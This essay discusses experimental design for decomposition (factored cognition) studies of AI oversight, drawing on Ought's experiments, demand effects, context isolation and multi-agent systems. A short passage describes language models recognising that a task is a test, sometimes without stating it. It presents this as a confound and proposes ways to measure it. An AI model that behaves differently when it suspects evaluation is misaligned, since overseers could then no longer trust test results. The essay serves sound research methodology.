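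One explanation is that many of these people were not paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson suggest this themselves, and *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises it as an objection to their reassuring conclusion. Inattention would not have protected Ought's experiments from the experimenters' expectations, because the participants spent many hours on the work and helped to improve it.

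Participants are often bad at guessing a study's hypothesis. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 72 students both versions of three classic decision-making experiments and asked what the researcher hoped to find. Under generous marking, 7% got the first right, 32% the second and 3% the third, although 88% could identify the hypothesis of an easy practice example. Yet 54% of 46 specialists had rated the first experiment "completely transparent". Researchers evidently can't rely on their own sense of what participants will guess. These results have little bearing on Ought's early volunteers, who already knew the hypothesis.

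There is also reason to expect experimenters' expectations to have smaller effects in a decomposition experiment than in a survey. Survey respondents can support a hypothesis about opinions by choosing the right opinion, but a judge who wants the tree to succeed still doesn't know which answer is correct and can only help by trying harder. An enthusiast may use the full time limit in the tree and put less effort into the dull comparison task, which would inflate the tree's lead even if neither group had extra information.

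### Prompts, examples and models that recognise a test

Language-model workers receive most of their shared framing in writing. An experimenter typically puts the same system prompt, a block of standing instructions, in front of every node's question. If the prompt mentions that some arguments are deceptive, every worker starts out suspicious. Expectations in a prompt can have a large effect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a user's wrong suggestion lowered their model's accuracy by 21 points when the model used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

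Worked examples can carry more specific hints. Suppose the prompt for the weighing node includes a solved example about a shopkeeper who burns down the shop for the insurance. The worker may pick fraud for the driver because fraud was the answer in the example. Even unrelated examples can hint at the answer if the surprising option is correct in all of them.

Experimenters also tend to rewrite prompts until the system works. If they do this on the test questions, the prompt becomes fitted to those questions, much as Ought's players became fitted to Pitchfork reviews. If they spend a week improving the tree's prompt and five minutes on the prompt for a single model, the comparison favours the tree for reasons unrelated to decomposition. They should tune prompts on separate texts and spend the same amount of time on each condition.

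The experimenter can measure the effect of the framing by running the no-window baseline twice, once with the full system prompt and examples and once with only the question, and comparing the scores.

A model may also recognise the design even if the prompt doesn't reveal it. Ought's write-ups and papers on debate are public, so a current model's training data probably describes experiments like these. This makes the model more like Ought's volunteers from OpenAI than a newly hired contractor. If it is given two confident answers, each supported by quotations, it may infer that one is deliberately false. GPT-4 Turbo could recognise novels even when the characters had been renamed, and a familiar kind of test is probably no harder to recognise.

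Leading models now often remark in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Experimenters can search for these remarks and compare the accuracy of workers who made them with that of workers who didn't, but a worker can recognise a test without writing it down. Varying the share of false claims from batch to batch helps whether or not workers mention the test, because a worker who assumes that half the claims are false, as is usual, will then be wrong.

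### Which safeguards are worth the trouble?

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, from the evidence in economics, that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. Ought's 2020 experiments lacked several parts of a good design, most of which Ought itself named.

Ought recommended separating the writing of claims from the writing of trees. One person who hasn't been told about trees could read the review and write a true and a false claim, and a coin toss could decide which one a second person has to defend. Some of these claims would not suit a small tree, so accuracy would probably fall, but the result would apply to more than a hand-picked set of claims.

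In Orne's research on hypnosis, the experimenter met hypnotised people and people pretending to be hypnotised in random order, without knowing which were which. Complete blinding is impossible in a decomposition tree, because a malicious expert has to know that the claim is false. But the staff who edit the steps, answer the judges' questions or decide which judgments to exclude for contamination don't need to know the right answer, and software can easily hide it from them.

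**Preregistration**, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, stops experimenters from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards. Ought set a threshold in advance, but based it on earlier work whose set-up was so different that the threshold was no use. The plan should also fix the number of judgments per step, which varied in 2020. That number matters because, at depth 2, Ought's rule came close to letting the lowest estimate decide. If each judge has a 10% chance of giving a sound step an estimate low enough to fail it, the step fails 34% of the time with four judges and 57% with eight. Preregistration doesn't keep information out of any node, so it can only complement the other measures.

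Experimenters should keep the judges' instructions fixed throughout an experiment. Ought changed its instructions partway through and thought this made no meaningful difference. If an experimenter can't avoid such changes, each version should be used with the same mix of conditions, so that no condition gets more of its judgments under the improved wording.

By October 2019, Ought had assembled a board of ten academics, including professors at Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley, to advise on its experiments. The film-review experiment appeared three months later. Staff had written its claims, and it was not preregistered. Ought may have collected much of the data before the board could comment. A board helps most if it sees the plan while the experimenters can still change it.

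Lambdin and Shaffer recommend asking participants to guess the hypothesis once the study is over. Orne warned that the experimenter and the participant may both prefer not to know, since an informed participant spoils the data, and advised interviewers to start with open questions and not to accept "I don't know". Orne also proposed showing the full procedure to people who never take part and asking what they think it is for. In a decomposition experiment, these people could also estimate the share of false claims. The same method works with a fresh copy of a language model, which can read a node's whole prompt and guess what experiment the prompt belongs to.

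The most direct way to measure the effect of expectations is to make them one of the experimental conditions, as Harris and Rosenthal suggest. Half of the workers hear that the tree should win, and the other half hear that a single judge should win. The results below are invented.

| What the workers hear | Tree's accuracy | Single judge's accuracy | Tree's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree should win | 58% | 45% | 13 points |
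| The single judge should win | 52% | 47% | 5 points |

The tree leads by nine points on average, and the expectation changes its lead by eight. An 80% chance of detecting an eight-point change would require about 1,200 root questions in each of the four cells, if no question appears in more than one. Ought's main analysis in 2020 had 49 root questions. Running human trees on that scale isn't feasible, but with AI workers the experimenter only has to change one sentence in the prompt and pay for the extra runs.

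## Can a node be told too little?

Most safeguards against leakage take information away from workers, and a worker with too little information can reason well and still be wrong. Ought ran into this in its film-review experiment. Several false claims rested on a short quotation that made them more than 60% likely to be true, although the full review made them less than 10% likely. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the review, then

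P(S | q) > 0.6 and P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who saw only the quotation and answered 60% had made no mistake.

### The high-school activists

The false claim about high-school activists had this structure. The reviewer used "rich kids" and "brats" to mock immature adults, and several remarks elsewhere in the review, including the line about the college graduate, suggest that the activists are older.

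A second expert could try to supply this context in a rebuttal of up to 200 characters. Suppose the supporting quotations alone make the claim 75% likely, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that the review contains five independent hints that the activists are adults, each twice as likely to appear if the activists are adults. Someone who reads the whole review divides the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and ends at about 9%. If the rebuttal has room for only one hint, such as that one activist finished college, the judge ends at 3 to 2, or 60%, and still believes the claim, because that hint doesn't settle the ages of the others.

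Ought believed a quotation of about 300 characters would have been enough in some trees. In others, the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short extract could replace it.

The length limit was only part of the problem. Rebuttals also had to consist of quotations, so the expert couldn't write "The reviewer means immature adults, and one has finished college", even though it takes fewer than 70 characters. Ought proposed letting experts rebut in their own words but had not tried it. Because the second expert had to attack every step, including the sound ones, the judge would then need some protection against false rebuttals, such as the ban on lying about the text in Ought's 2019 game.

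Quotations also cannot show that something is missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics caused the excitement. The reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the rebutter had no line to quote against it. Ought found that overlooked gaps like this contributed to eight of the nine false claims that the trees accepted at moderate settings.

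The trees also wrongly rejected 12 true claims, and in six of these the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one review describes at length the small humiliations that a woman called Ruth puts up with until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer likes the film, but almost no single sentence shows this on its own.

### Ten minutes each

Relay players knew too little for a different reason: they were allowed to see everything but had no time to read it. According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require programming, and solved four.

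Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their volunteers would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. Four out of 40 is a low success rate against that estimate, but the volunteers spent only 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem on average. Fifteen problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes of work. A lone programmer might also have failed to solve many of these in the same time.

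The individual problems are more informative than the total. On Prize Strings, three players in a row built on each other's work and reached the right answer in no more time than a fast solo attempt. On another problem, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million. The chain of 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours between them, failed at least partly because one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and no player found the error in their ten minutes.

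One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read the problem and the earlier attempts. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a well-defined task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that required no understanding of the larger problem. This is some evidence for self-contained subquestions, although somebody had to understand the problem well enough to know that a fast prime test would help.

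According to a less flattering, second-hand account from another participant, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Any of the four successes that happened this way doesn't show that the relay worked either.

### What the slowdown is made of

The added time is clearer in Ought's reading-comprehension sessions, where Ought estimated that decomposing a question took about twelve times as long as having one person answer it. Ought attributed this to overhead and thought its participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

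The increase has at least three sources. Writing subquestions and reading answers takes time even for someone who remembers everything. Isolated workers have to reconstruct context that a single person would already have, or make mistakes because they can't. The participants were also still learning to work this way.

Some of the failures in Relay may also have come from the players' lack of skill, which varied a lot and left some unable to solve the problems in any format. Most players were also strangers to one another and could not be sure that the code they inherited was sound. Goldhaber later told a reader that it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the failures. The write-up concludes only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

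In July 2018, Ought planned sessions with true isolation and meant to compare the isolated workers with a single person doing the entire recursive breakdown. That comparison could have separated out one of these drawbacks. Ought's next update, that December, described the group sessions but gave no result for the comparison.

Adding an ordinary solo attempt makes the logic easier to see. These figures are invented, but they are in line with Ought's estimate.

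| Who does the work | Minutes of work per question |
|---|---|
| One person, answering directly | 8 |
| One person, working through the whole tree | 40 |
| A different, isolated person at each node | 95 |

Here, splitting the question into a tree adds 32 minutes, and isolating the workers adds another 55. If splitting had accounted for nearly all of those 87 minutes, showing workers more context would have saved almost no time.

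The experimenter would need to compare accuracy as well as time, because isolated workers may finish quickly and be wrong. Both groups should have equal practice, and participants should be randomly assigned to conditions. The person working alone must not read the whole passage first, since they would then already have an answer and the tree would not contribute to it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a similar test with AI workers, comparing decomposition in one context with factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in isolation. Isolation lowered their model's accuracy by only about four points, but the model answered these questions almost as well without any decomposition.

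### Is failure under isolation informative?

The case for strict isolation is that the factored cognition hypothesis is about workers who don't understand the whole problem. No worker would understand it in a tree large enough to check the work of a system that knows more than any human. If a small tree succeeds only because every worker knows the root question and the state of the search, its success may not carry over to a large tree, where that much context no longer fits into any node.

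Critics within AI safety think the failures were predictable. Companies have long divided up cognitive work and, in their view, do it badly. When a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know the business, the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner with legal training, despite a strong financial incentive to close the gap. One engineer argues that ten people can design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding overlaps heavily, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would produce nothing. The critics accept that production lines and competitive markets divide some work well, but they doubt that people can divide nearly every problem, which a general method of oversight would require.

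Supporters answer that human organisations are a poor guide to trees of AI workers. Copies of one model have no careers to protect, and people need to work out a good protocol for them only once. The trees could also be vastly larger than any company. Before anyone played Relay, at least one supporter predicted that it would be extremely slow on hard problems.

The same side also replies that nobody should expect a handful of people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they haven't read, and that the method could still work for AI systems even if people never manage this. For its human experiments, Ought picked tasks where success would help build a case for safety but failure would not refute the method. It always expected to need larger trees, with software reusing stored answers.

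This seems a fair account of the strategy. If only success counts as evidence, a leak that produces a false success does far more damage than excessive isolation, which only adds a failure that will be discounted. So Ought had good reason to err on the strict side. But an experiment whose failures never count can't change the minds of critics or anyone else. The solution is to rerun a failed tree with more context, for example by showing every worker the root question. If it then succeeds, the missing context was the obstacle, and if it fails again, the critics have a stronger case.

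### Passing context on purpose

People who build teams of AI agents need a product that works and have no stake in any hypothesis about isolation. In June 2025 two companies published apparently opposite advice. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes one of its principles, "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the record of everything an agent has read and done.

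Walden Yan's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) gives an example of sub-agents that are told too little. A main agent has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one sub-agent for the background and another for the bird. The first might produce something that looks like a Mario game, and the second a bird that fits neither game. Both followed their instructions, but the instructions left out context the main agent had. Giving both sub-agents the main agent's full trace doesn't solve this if they work at the same time, because each makes small decisions that the other can't see.

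A day later Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent starts several sub-agents that search in parallel. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says the separate context windows are an advantage because each sub-agent condenses a lot of material for the lead agent. The system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal evaluation.

Some of that gain probably came from reading more. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a set of obscure web-search questions, where token usage explained 80% of the variation in performance. To attribute a gain to the division of labour, an experimenter has to give the single agent the same token budget.

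The two companies disagreed less than it appeared, because their tasks differed. A search agent reads and reports, while a coding agent makes choices that other code has to match. Anthropic's later *Building multi-agent systems* recommends splitting work only where the context can be truly isolated. A team of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. But an agent that looks up a customer's order can read thousands of tokens of history and return fewer than a hundred, without needing a description of the product's fault. In the car-crash tree, the search nodes are like the order lookup, and the motive nodes, which have to decide what matters, are closer to the Flappy Bird agents.

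Cognition (2026) announced in April that it had changed its view and now used several agents for a few specific jobs, of which code review is the most relevant here. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the reviewing agent deliberately receives none of the coding agent's context, and it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. Cognition says that a reviewer with a short context pays closer attention, and that one that hasn't seen the user's instructions will question bad instructions. The coding agent, which knows the instructions, then discards complaints that conflict with them.

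These figures include no reviewer who saw everything, so they don't show that isolation helps. The arrangement is still instructive because it withholds context from people whose fresh opinion is useful and gives it to those who have to decide. A decomposition experiment could do the same by isolating the workers who check evidence and telling the worker who weighs it why the question matters.

### Reporting what each node saw

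Whether extra context counts as a leak depends on the claim the experiment is testing. Cognition's full trace would be a serious leak in one of Ought's trees, but it may be what a coding team needs.

| Claim under test | What a node may know | What would be a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lack the big picture can answer a question together | Its subquestion and its window | The root question, or findings that the design did not send |
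| Workers who each read one page can answer questions about a book | The root question too | Another page, or an unplanned summary of one |
| A team of agents beats one agent with the same token budget | Everything the team has found | Help from outside, such as the correct answer |

An experimenter who gives nodes more context after a failed pilot is usually testing a different claim than before. This is legitimate as long as the write-up states the claim actually tested. For every kind of node, the write-up should also include the exact text that workers saw, whether they knew the root question, and which other nodes they had handled.

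With that record, readers can apply a stricter standard than the experimenter did. Suppose the scene worker in the car-crash tree mentions the seat belt because the question explained that the tree was looking for a motive. The question is well written for a test of whether one-page readers can understand a book, but anyone testing whether workers can manage without global context must count it as a leak and discard that tree's result.
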